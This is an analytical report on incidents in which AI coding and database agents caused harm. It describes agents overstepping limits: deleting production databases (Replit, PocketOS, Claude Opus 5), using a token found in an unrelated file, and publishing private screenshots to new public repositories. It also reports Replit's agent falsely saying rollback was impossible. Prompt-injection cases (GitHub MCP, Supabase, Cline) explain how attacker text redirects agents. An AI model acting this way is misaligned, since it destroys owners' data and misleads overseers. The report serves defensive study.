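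But none of the ten entries specifically covers an agent that tries to do its task and acts on the wrong database, folder or account. Wang and colleagues found 72 incidents that caused harm outside demonstrations and evaluations, 62 of which had no attacker. The most common cause was acting on the wrong target, which accounted for 23 of the 72.

How an incident is classified affects which remedy people look for. An agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the deletion as their example of a rogue agent, a category they associate with misalignment and concealment. Wang and colleagues trace it to a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. Giving development its own database would have protected the live data under either explanation.

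### An illustration: 24 combinations to guard

Suppose an agent looks after a small online shop. Strangers can write to three of the sources it reads: support emails, public bug reports and the web server's logs. It holds credentials for four systems: the code repository, the cloud account, the customer database and the backups. With each credential, it can do damage by deleting something or sending data out. The operator then has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations of source, credential and damage to guard against, such as a bug report that leads the agent to delete the backups.

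Because the numbers multiply, each new connection adds several combinations. A fourth outside source would raise the total to 32, while a fifth credential instead would raise it to 30. Removing the credential for the backups would lower the original total to 18.

Suppose the operator divides the work between two agents, one that reads all three outside sources but holds no credentials and another that holds all four credentials but never reads the sources. The first agent has 3 × 0 × 2 = 0 combinations, although it could still leak the emails it reads if it has any way to send them out.

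The two agents still have to communicate. If the reading agent writes free-text summaries, one of them may repeat a stranger's instruction. The summaries then count as one outside source for the acting agent, which leaves 1 × 4 × 2 = 8 combinations. If the reading agent can pass on only a ticket number and one of five fixed categories, the message cannot contain an instruction, though a stranger could still get a ticket into the wrong category.

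The acting agent can also do harm by mistake, with no outsider involved. It has four credentials and can do two kinds of damage with each, which makes 4 × 2 = 8 ways to do harm. Dividing the work doesn't change that number. If the operator revokes the backup credential and removes delete permission from the other three, three ways remain.

The 24 combinations aren't equally likely, so removing 8 of them doesn't necessarily reduce the risk by a third. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents as offline tests, ran five models on them, and compared the results with matched controls that lacked only the suspected cause. In tests built around untrusted instructions, the share of runs that ended in harm ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 28% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In tests with a malicious or altered component, it ranged from 49% to 73%. In the controls for both groups, at most 1% of runs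 ended in harm.

Two agents with 24 combinations each could therefore face very different risks, depending on the model and on what strangers can influence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may still be vulnerable despite its 0% rate, because the tests recreated attacks that were already public and a determined attacker would try others. The rates also apply only once an agent encounters the hazard. To estimate the probability of harm, an operator would also need to know how often that happens, which the tests did not measure.

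## What goes wrong when agents write and release code?

A change to a program passes several checkpoints before users run it. At each one, a developer used to check details such as who had reported the bug, which lines had changed or whether a new package was worth installing. An agent can now take a change past all of these checkpoints in one session.

| Stage | What the agent trusts | What a person used to check |
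|---|---|---|
| Reading the repository | Bug reports, comments and configuration files, some of them written by strangers | Whether a report made sense and who had sent it |
| Editing | Its own judgement of which files the task involves | The list of changed lines |
| Installing packages | The package's name and whoever can publish under it | Whether the project needed the package and who made it |
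| Testing | That passing tests mean a finished task | What the tests covered and what else had changed |
| Merging | The description and evidence attached to the change, often its own work | The change itself, read by a second developer |
| Publishing | Whatever is in the shared code, and the token that permits a release | What the release contained and who had started it |

Developers skipped some of these checks long before agents existed, and two of the attacks described below began with faults in ordinary automation.

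### Reading: a bug report that opened private projects

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is the original account of the GitHub weakness in which a stranger's bug report leads an agent to publish private data. Researchers at the security company set up a public repository and several private ones, then posted a bug report containing instructions in the public one. They asked Claude 4 Opus, through Anthropic's desktop app, to look at the open reports. The agent read the private repositories and opened a public pull request that revealed the name of a private project, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

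The repositories existed only for the demonstration, so nobody was harmed. The app asks its user to confirm each tool call, so the user could have stopped the leak. But Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

The weakness was not in the server's code, so GitHub could not simply patch it. Invariant Labs recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have kept the private projects out of reach. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls to public repositories and blocking any that contain a password or key, unless the user overrides the block. The scan does not protect other private information, such as a salary.

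In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter that removes invisible text from bug reports and pull requests before the model reads them, but visible instructions still get through. The same update introduced an optional "lockdown mode", which in public projects shows the agent only text from people who have permission to change the code. Owners who want the agent to help with strangers' bug reports have to leave this mode off. According to GitLab's advisories for the GitHub MCP server (2026), the mode also had a flaw that made a server shared by several users run everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials.

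Opening a project can be dangerous even if the model never follows an instruction in it. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in software that its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, uses inside code editors. If a developer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. The developer had to decide whether to trust the project before having much chance to read it.

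### Editing and testing: changes nobody asked for

A developer who asks an agent to test one function expects a result and an otherwise unchanged project. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents do more than they were asked. Its benchmark has about 7,400 small tasks based on 115 real GitHub projects. In each task, the agent has to write a missing function, delete a file, move a function into another file, or run or test a function.

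The researchers checked the runs for 11 kinds of fault, including failing the task. They detected some, such as edits to unrelated files, by comparing the project's files before and after each run. They used a language model to check the agent's logs for others, such as unnecessary changes to the computer's software or settings, and to judge whether the agent had done the task.

The results for Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, show how a completed task can hide other changes:

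| Share of Claude Code's runs | Writing a function | Deleting files or moving functions between files | Running or testing a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the task | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Left a file nobody requested | 4.7% | 2% | 79% |
| Changed an unrelated file | 1% | 8% | 8.5% |
| Deleted a file without being asked | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Changed software or settings unnecessarily | 9.8% | 11% | 28% |

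When Claude Code had to run or test a function, it failed in 0.5% of runs but left unrequested files in 79%, so almost all the runs that left files had completed the task. Tests of the function would not reveal these files, because they check only whether the function works.

Most of these leftovers, such as forgotten test scripts, are harmless clutter that somebody can delete. The 12% of runs with an unrequested deletion are more worrying, although some tasks required the agent to find and remove a stray file, and some agents removed the wrong one. A developer can usually restore a deleted file from the project's history. Installing an unneeded package is a potential security problem because the installation can run a stranger's code. But the benchmark has no attackers and does not test for stolen data, so its percentages do not measure how often agents cause security harm.

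Do and colleagues compared the judging model with people and found that the two agreed on whether the agent had made unnecessary changes to the computer in 92.5% of cases, but on whether it had done its task in only 72%. The 0.5% failure rate is therefore a rough estimate. The 79% figure is more reliable because it comes from comparing files. All the agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

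The program around the model greatly affected how often agents made unnecessary changes to the computer. With the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent OpenHands made such changes in 53% of the tasks that involved running or testing a function, compared with 11% for smolagents. The researchers trace many of OpenHands' unnecessary changes to a file tool that keeps write permission even when the task only requires reading.

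Written rules telling the agents to be careful helped little. The average rate across all 11 faults rose from 12.8% to 13.0% for smolagents and fell from 18.2% to 17.0% for OpenHands, and both failed more tasks. The researchers then gave the agents narrower tools, such as one that can edit only a single function, and had a model choose which rules and tools each task needed. The rates fell to 6.1% for smolagents and 12.3% for OpenHands. OpenHands improved less, partly because it could still use its general file editor and the shell to get around the narrow tools.

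### Installing: the Nx packages

Developers install Nx, a set of tools for building software, about 6 million times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. The packages stayed available for four hours, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx makers' own account. Installing one ran a script that collected passwords, keys and tokens and posted them in a public GitHub repository.

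The script also looked for coding agents on the victim's computer, started them with confirmation requests switched off, and prompted them to list files that might contain something valuable. The agents had no sure way to tell the script from their user, because it ran under the user's account.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the s1ngularity attack exposed secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 distinct, verified secrets. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories containing the stolen data. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk.

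Ordinary code did most of the damage, and the agents contributed little to the theft. About half of the victims had one of the three agents that the script could use, and many of those agents were not set up properly. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it may read blocked almost a quarter of its runs. The agents helped steal data in fewer than a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files taken this way contained fewer than 100 working secrets. Refusals are still weak protection, because the attackers reworded the request during the attack and the wording affected how often the models refused.

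Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes how the attack affected one company. An employee's code editor updated an Nx plugin, which ran the malicious script and gave the attackers the employee's GitHub token. Within three days, intruders had used that token to gain full control of the company's AWS account. They did this through the build pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases the company's code, because its credential could create new administrators. The intruders copied files, terminated production servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public. Google Cloud advises that a pipeline that only updates existing systems should not be able to create roles.

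The attack on Nx itself had begun with an automated check of pull request titles that ran text in a title as a command. Attackers used this flaw to steal the token for publishing on npm. No language model was involved at that point. Nx's developers recognised the false releases because they lacked the signed proof of origin that real ones carry, but npm lets people install packages without it. Nx no longer publishes with a stored token, and a person must now approve every release.

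### Merging: what the reviewer never sees

A reviewer can check the change proposed in a pull request, but may not know what the agent did elsewhere to prepare it. Glow's *PixelLeak* documents a leak that happened this way, without any attacker. The security company found more than 13,000 internal images in public GitHub repositories, posted by or for developers at over 300 organisations. The images showed customer billing records and unreleased features.

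The developers had asked their agents to show that a visual change worked, usually with before-and-after pictures. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains that GitHub's command-line program could add text to a pull request but not pictures, which a person could drag into a browser window. Many agents got around this by uploading the pictures to a new repository that anyone could open, then adding links to the private pull request. The reviewer saw the pictures and had no obvious reason to ask where they were stored.

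Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code on a private test project, a Minesweeper game. The agent reasoned that GitHub would not display images from a private repository and that the task allowed no extra files in the project. It concluded that it had to store the images elsewhere, "so I created a new public repo". It could have told the developer that it had no private way to show them.

The practice also spread between agents. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill within a week and used it to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings. About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one gitshot user at a financial firm exposed a withdrawal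 screen for a named client.

Companies' usual checks missed the leak. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's personal username, which a scan of the company's own GitHub account does not cover. Scanners for leaked passwords also read text rather than images. Glow began notifying the organisations on 9 September 2026 and advises companies to check the personal accounts of everyone who contributes code, including former employees. Glow counted images that anyone could have viewed, so its total does not show how many strangers viewed them. Glow sells security products, but its lab test and the published reasoning make its explanation of the cause convincing.

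*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a similar improvisation. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it collected all the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords, and exposed live credentials. Part of the account comes from the assistant's own admission, which is weaker evidence than a log of its tool calls.

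### Security flaws in the code itself

The code an agent writes can also be insecure, even if nothing leaks while the agent works. One flaw is leaked secrets, which GitGuardian found about twice as often in commits made with Claude Code as in public commits in general. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala look for many kinds of flaws in 4,022 pull requests from agents including Copilot, Claude and Devin. They use a language model to search 16,112 file changes for "security smells", patterns in code that suggest a risk.

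A smell is only a possible flaw, since a flagged password may be a dummy value for a test. If the password is real, a developer may have added it rather than the agent. Sakib and colleagues therefore also check how many of the flagged secrets are real and who added them. Their broader concern is that agents produce pull requests faster than people can review them, so even an agent that makes no more mistakes per line than a developer could get more mistakes into the shared code.

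Agents can also help catch flaws. In May, GitHub (2026) made secret scanning through its MCP server generally available for repositories that have its Secret Protection feature, so a coding agent can look for exposed credentials while it works. This helps against the kind of leak that GitGuardian counts, but it does not detect missing checks on users' permissions, and somebody has to make sure that the agent runs the scan.

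Agents can also fix old flaws, including ones that people wrote, but a count of smells in new code leaves out those fixes. Neither that count nor GitGuardian's leak rate is enough to show whether agents make software less secure overall. To find out, researchers would have to count the flaws that agents add and remove, and compare both numbers with those for developers doing similar work.

### Publishing: Amazon Q and Cline

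Users generally trust a new version of a program because it comes from the same maker as the last one. In July 2025, that trust nearly caused serious damage to users of Amazon Q Developer. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an attacker used a GitHub token with too broad a scope, found in the extension's build settings, to add malicious code to the extension's public repository. The automated release process then included that code in version 1.84.0.

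According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the added code was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line agent on the user's computer. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) describes the code's purpose as deleting users' files and cloud resources. The user's own agent would have deleted them, using whatever credentials it could access.

The attacker's code did not work because it contained a syntax error, and AWS found that it had changed nothing in any customer's systems. None of the checks before the release had stopped the code. AWS replaced the token, removed the code and issued version 1.85.0.

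The attacker in the Amazon Q case intended to use the agent to cause harm, while the attacker of Cline, another coding agent, got in through an AI agent in its developers' build pipeline. The developers used that agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a way for outsiders to take control of the sorting process through prompt injection. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown attacker exploited the same flaw eight days later.

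The agent followed an instruction in the title of a bug report, which anyone could write. A person sorting reports would probably have found the instruction odd and ignored it. Nx had also lost its publishing token through a title, but in that case an ordinary script ran the text as a command.

Sorting bug reports should not give anyone the power to release software, but in this case the attacker obtained the token for publishing Cline on npm. Snyk attributes the wider access to a combination of the injected instruction, weak handling of credentials and a poisoned build cache. A build cache stores files that later builds reuse, so someone who controls a minor job may be able to influence a more important one that shares the cache.

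According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the attacker published a version of Cline's command-line program on 17 February. The only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, the agent that runs with all the rights of its user. Within about eight hours, Cline had released a corrected version and cancelled the token.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, which may include repeated downloads and automated builds. Cline makes a fair point that OpenClaw, which the attacker chose to install, is a legitimate project and that the release delivered no malicious code. But the same token would have let the attacker publish a program that stole passwords, as the false Nx packages had done six months earlier.

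## What goes wrong when agents query and change databases?

Developers can replace a bad release with a corrected one, as Cline did within about eight hours, but damage to customer records is harder to undo. Leaked records can't be made private again, and deleted records can be recovered only if a copy exists. Leaks and deletions need different protection, because an agent with read-only access may still leak a whole customer list, and an agent that can't read private data may still delete the table that holds it.

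### Limits that a database can set

A database checks each request against the permissions of the account that sends it. Administrators usually group these permissions into roles, which determine what an account may do with which tables or columns. A shop's reporting role might only allow reading the orders table. Row-level rules narrow access further, so that each customer can see only their own orders.

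Two other ways to limit agents rely on copies of the database. A read-only replica is an up-to-date copy that accepts no changes. A separate test database holds data that developers don't mind losing.

| Limit | Against unwanted reading | Against unwanted changes | How an administrator's key gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Blocks tables and columns outside the role | Blocks operations outside the role, such as deleting a table | It carries every permission, or can grant itself more |
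| Row-level rule | Hides other people's rows | Protects those rows from edits | The database often exempts administrators from the rule |
| Read-only replica | No help, since the copy holds the same private data | Protects the original | It opens the original directly |
| Separate test database | Helps if the test data is invented or disguised | Confines mistakes to the test data | It may open both databases |

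*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn plain language into database queries, recommends giving agents read-only roles and masking personal details, such as credit card numbers, in the results. Masking matters because a read-only role prevents damage to the data but doesn't keep it private.

### A support message that exposed private rows

Supabase provides databases for apps and publishes an MCP server that connects agents to those databases. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises a demonstration by the security company General Analysis. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains instructions from a stranger. The agent follows the instructions by reading a private table of tokens and adding its contents to the ticket, where the stranger can see them.

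The agent had connected with a role that bypasses all row-level rules. Willison points out that this one MCP server supplied every part of the lethal trifecta, including a way to send data out, because the agent could write to the ticket.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied in September that no customer had reported a leak of this kind. It also objected that MCP does not bypass row-level rules, which "remain fully enforced", although the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. The two descriptions are compatible because the database applied its rules to the accounts they cover, but the agent's account was exempt, so the stranger would still have got the tokens.

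Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands found in the data, and had experimented with models that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't remove it, and Supabase concluded that people should never connect agents directly to production data. It gave this advice knowing that many newcomers who build apps with AI have no test database and no security team. An agent that works only on test data also can't investigate a problem that appears only in live records.

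Willison notes that the server's read-only mode would have stopped this attack, because the agent could not have written to the ticket. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in that mode, because the agent may reveal private data in its output. An agent that can send email or open web pages could also pass the data on that way. According to Supabase's documentation, the server can reach every project in the organisation unless a separate setting limits it to one.

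*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) proposes checking query results. The system would trace each value in a result to its source and withhold any unsanitised text written by outsiders. Agents could then write their own queries, whereas some existing defences restrict them to queries that developers have prepared. But an agent that handles support tickets needs to read what outsiders wrote.

### Turning employees' questions into queries

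Private data can also reach the wrong person without an attack. Some companies let employees ask questions in ordinary language and have a model write the query in SQL, the language most databases use. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sales analyst who asks which departments have the highest sales per employee. The analyst is allowed to read the sales table but not the employees' department assignments, and the obvious query needs both.

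The researchers started from three existing collections of questions and databases. For each database, a model invented plausible job roles with permissions for individual columns and operations, and people then checked the roles. This produced 21,502 question-role pairs across 53 databases. Each system received the role's permissions as text and had to either refuse the question or write a query that stayed within those permissions.

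Many systems that had scored well with unrestricted access did much worse under access restrictions, because they often wrote forbidden queries. This drop was especially common among open-weight models. Some models worked out the permissions correctly in their reasoning but still wrote a forbidden query. Further training and examples in the prompt helped little.

Fei and colleagues argue that the database should still enforce the permissions. It can do so only if each query identifies the person asking. If the agent uses one credential for every employee, as in the earlier payroll example, the database checks the agent's permissions instead of the analyst's.

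Even when role permissions are enforced correctly, someone allowed to read hourly wages and hours worked can calculate a salary they are not supposed to see. The benchmark does not cover this kind of leak.

### Replit: one database for testing and live use

Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent part of July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent. Replit is a platform where people create software largely by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and SaaStr says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

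According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after some of its queries came back empty. Those commands reached live data because Replit apps then used one database for both development and production, which Lemkin's team had not realised. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's system offered no way to enforce it.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

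SaaStr describes the false account as attempted concealment, but it also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollbacks. Without that information, the agent could have given a wrong answer without trying to conceal anything. The agent's widely quoted statement that it "panicked", which Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reproduces, is weak evidence of why the commands ran, because the agent produced it when Lemkin questioned it afterwards. Lemkin later told Fortune that he had since learned more about AI and would now have challenged the agent when it told him it had deleted the database.

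Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the company's system was at fault, writing that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that he also pointed to Replit's one-click restore, offered a refund and promised an investigation.

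The Stack is more sceptical of Lemkin's side. It notes that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't check what he told the agent. It also considers "production" a grand word for a quickly built pet project. Both parties agree, though, that an agent doing development work could delete live data, and this was possible regardless of how the prompts were worded.

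Within days, Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases. It also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

Replit's current documentation describes a stricter arrangement in which the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a replica. Replit also uses soft deletion, so it can restore a production database for up to seven days after the owner removes it by mistake.

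The Replit agent's work can still affect live data when the owner publishes a new version, because publishing applies structural changes from the development database, including deleted tables and columns, to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the owner's approval, but an owner who doesn't read the warnings could approve a deletion by mistake. An owner who has renamed a column must confirm the rename, or the column's data will be lost.

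Some apps continued to share databases long after the incident. Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so the original and the copy used the same data. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026.

### PocketOS: a token found in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the loss happened on the afternoon of Friday, 24 April 2026.

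Cursor's agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment at Railway, the company's hosting provider, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk), although nobody had asked for a deletion. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for the deletion too. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold the production database.

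When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane presents this as a confession that the agent had broken every one of its safety rules. However, the rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in Git, the program that tracks versions of code, and did not mention databases. A careful engineer would have applied the same caution to a database, but a written rule about one tool does not reliably prevent an agent from taking harmful actions in another.

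PocketOS had no recent backup it could reach, so it restored one that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some new customers were still paying for accounts that were missing from the restored database.

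Railway published its account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after it had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery. The three months of data that Crane first reported missing were therefore unavailable for about three days.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that each one was "effectively root", with an administrator's full rights. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, and that this one had the broadest access available. He concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

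Each is partly right. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But Railway's narrower tokens restricted where they could be used, not which actions they allowed, and none on Abdelwahab's list was limited to domain settings. If Crane had needed to change the live site's domains, a token for the production project might still have allowed the deletion.

Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says the deletion request made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Data did survive, but only in copies that PocketOS could not see or restore. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

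Crane blames Cursor for safety features that failed, and Railway for its tokens, its backups and an interface that deleted a volume without confirmation. Railway blames the agent's interpretation of its task, an overly powerful token and an old route into its system. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

When someone deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, they had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request directly, the volume was deleted immediately. Both parties accept that the missing delay mattered. Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* that the 48-hour soft delete now covers both routes. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make clearer what each token can access.

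Crane had asked for further safeguards, including tokens limited to particular operations and a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, but the soft delete helps only if somebody notices within two days. It also applies only to deleted volumes, so it would not bring back rows that an agent deleted from a working database.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects an agent can access. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project if the user has given it access to that project, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he claims that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

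### Claude Opus 5: a live database mistaken for a disposable one

On 28 July 2026, an agent erased a live database with a command meant mainly for comparing database structures. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reproduces the start of the developer's Reddit post about it. The developer had connected Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, to a personal web project and wrote that it erased the database "within 10 mins". Earlier models had worked on the project without erasing the database.

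Antipov (2026) gives a fuller account in the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer had let the agent run commands and repair the database's structure without supervision. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure. For some comparisons, Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from the project's stored instructions. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead.

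Prisma reset all 22 tables. The site lost its users, reviews, likes and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the outdated stored instructions did not include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

A person approving each command might have missed this mistake, because the danger was in an address. Supabase's read-only mode would probably not have helped either, because it restricts the MCP server, and Prisma connected directly to the Supabase-hosted database. A role without permission to delete tables would have made the reset fail.

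This agent reported its mistake more honestly than Replit's agent did. Within minutes it wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. An honest report lets the owner start recovery sooner, but the agent had already reset all the tables.

In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a Gemini 3.1 Pro user similarly reports that a Supabase database was wiped while the agent was trying to fix a problem with administrator access. The explanation comes from the agent itself, and nobody else has confirmed it.

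### How far a narrower role helps

These incidents became public because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often a restricted role would have prevented the damage. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested this on a fictional shop. In nine database systems, they gave six small models tasks with hidden hazards. One task was to clean up staging, which the agent could confuse with production. Another was to remove everything an application did not use, although a backup copy of the orders was stored beside the live tables.

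When agents had the access that each database's quick-start guide provides, the share of trials that ended in permanent data loss ranged from zero on Cassandra to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Agents also made destructive mistakes on Cassandra, but it takes a snapshot before it deletes or empties a table. Loss rates varied about as much by model, from 3.0% to 16.8%, as they did by database.

In more than half of the trials with a loss, only the backup copy disappeared. The highest rate of losing original records was 11%, on Valkey, where the production data was in the database that every connection opens first. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials with a loss, the agent emptied production while trying to empty staging.

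The researchers then gave the agents the narrower roles that vendors recommend or, for Kafka, one they designed themselves. These roles generally prevent an agent from deleting whole tables, but most still let it delete rows. The narrower roles eliminated the loss of original records on Valkey and Kafka. The loss hardly changed on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, where between a third and just over half of it came from an instruction hidden in the shop's data that told the agent to delete records. An agent that never needs to delete rows should therefore not have permission to do so, even if its role already prevents it from deleting tables.

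In a separate test that used scripted mistakes and no model, the minimum backup that each vendor describes recovered all the lost records on the four systems tested: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Kaya and colleagues note that in both the Replit and PocketOS cases, the data survived in a layer that the agent could not reach. Reports from the agents in their trials were less reliable for recovery. In at least a fifth of the trials that caused damage, the agent gave no usable description of what it had done, usually because it had reached its 15-turn limit.

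The experiment also recreated part of what happened at PocketOS. The researchers left an administrator's credential in one of the shop's tables. In 24 of 4,032 trials with the narrower roles, an agent read and used the credential, mostly after the database refused a request. The rate is low because agents rarely came across the credential. When they did, Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of 70 trials and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34.

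This count was not part of the study's original plan. In the one task designed to test for such behaviour, no agent found the credential. Agents guessed at administrator accounts in 127 of 288 trials, but the database refused every attempt.

A company can't predict its own results from these percentages because the models were much smaller than those in the incidents, the tasks deliberately contained traps, and the researchers, who make a database tool, built the connections that the agents used. The PocketOS incident shows that a large model can also use a key it was never given. An operator who assigns an agent a narrow role therefore also has to remove credentials that grant wider access from the files and tables the agent can read.

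## What goes wrong when agents manage servers and cloud systems?

A database role can stop an agent from deleting a table, but it doesn't protect the server that the database runs on. An agent with a credential for the cloud account can delete the database, its backups and the network around it. Infrastructure as code makes this easier, because one command can remove an entire system.

### How Terraform decides what to delete

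Terraform relies on the engineer's configuration files, which list what should exist, and on a state file, which records each item Terraform has created and the identifier the cloud provider gave it. Without the state file, Terraform can't match "main database" in the configuration to a particular database that is already running.

To change something, the engineer edits the configuration and asks Terraform for a plan. Terraform compares the configuration with the state file and the cloud provider's current data, then lists the changes it would make. It creates items that appear only in the configuration, deletes items that appear only in the state file, and changes or replaces items that differ. The apply step carries out the plan and updates the state file. A separate destroy command deletes everything recorded in the state file. Terraform normally shows the planned changes and waits for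 the user to type "yes", but an auto-approve option skips this confirmation.

The state file therefore determines which real machines a command affects. Suppose a shop's configuration lists 40 items, all of them running. Someone runs Terraform from a computer that lacks the state file and interrupts it after it has created 10 unwanted duplicates. What the next command does depends on which state file is in the folder:

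| State file in the folder | What a plan lists | What destroy deletes |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's original file | No changes | All 40 live items |
| No file | 40 items to create | Nothing |
| A new file recording the 10 duplicates | 30 items to create | The 10 duplicates |

With the new state file in place, `terraform destroy` is a sensible way to clean up. If someone swaps in the original file, the same command deletes the live shop. Terraform doesn't label items as live or left over. An ordinary `terraform apply` can do similar damage if the shop's state file ends up beside another project's configuration. The shop's items are missing from that configuration, so the plan lists them for deletion.

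### DataTalks.Club: an accurate file in the wrong folder

Alexey Grigorev teaches Terraform and runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), he describes how Claude Code deleted the community's course platform on the night of 26 February 2026.

Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS. The agent advised him to give it a separate Terraform project, but he added it to the existing one so that both sites could share a private network, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. This meant that a Terraform mistake on the new site could also affect the courses. He had also just changed laptops and thought the state file was in AWS's online storage, but it was still on his old computer.

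1. **The duplicates.** At about 10 p.m., the agent ran a plan and began to apply it without the state file. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says the plan listed about 100 items when he expected five or six. He had turned off permission checks, so the agent was already creating them while he took this in. He stopped it partway.
2. **The clean-up.** He told the agent to find the duplicates through AWS's command line and delete only those. Meanwhile, he packed the Terraform folder on his old computer into an archive, copied it across and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
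3. **The swap.** The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder. This replaced the state file there with the one that recorded production, and Grigorev didn't notice.
4. **The deletion.** Some duplicates were hard to remove individually, so the agent proposed using destroy, since Terraform had created them. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. At about 11 p.m., the command deleted the database, the servers and the network. The database had held 2.5 years of homework, projects and course rankings.

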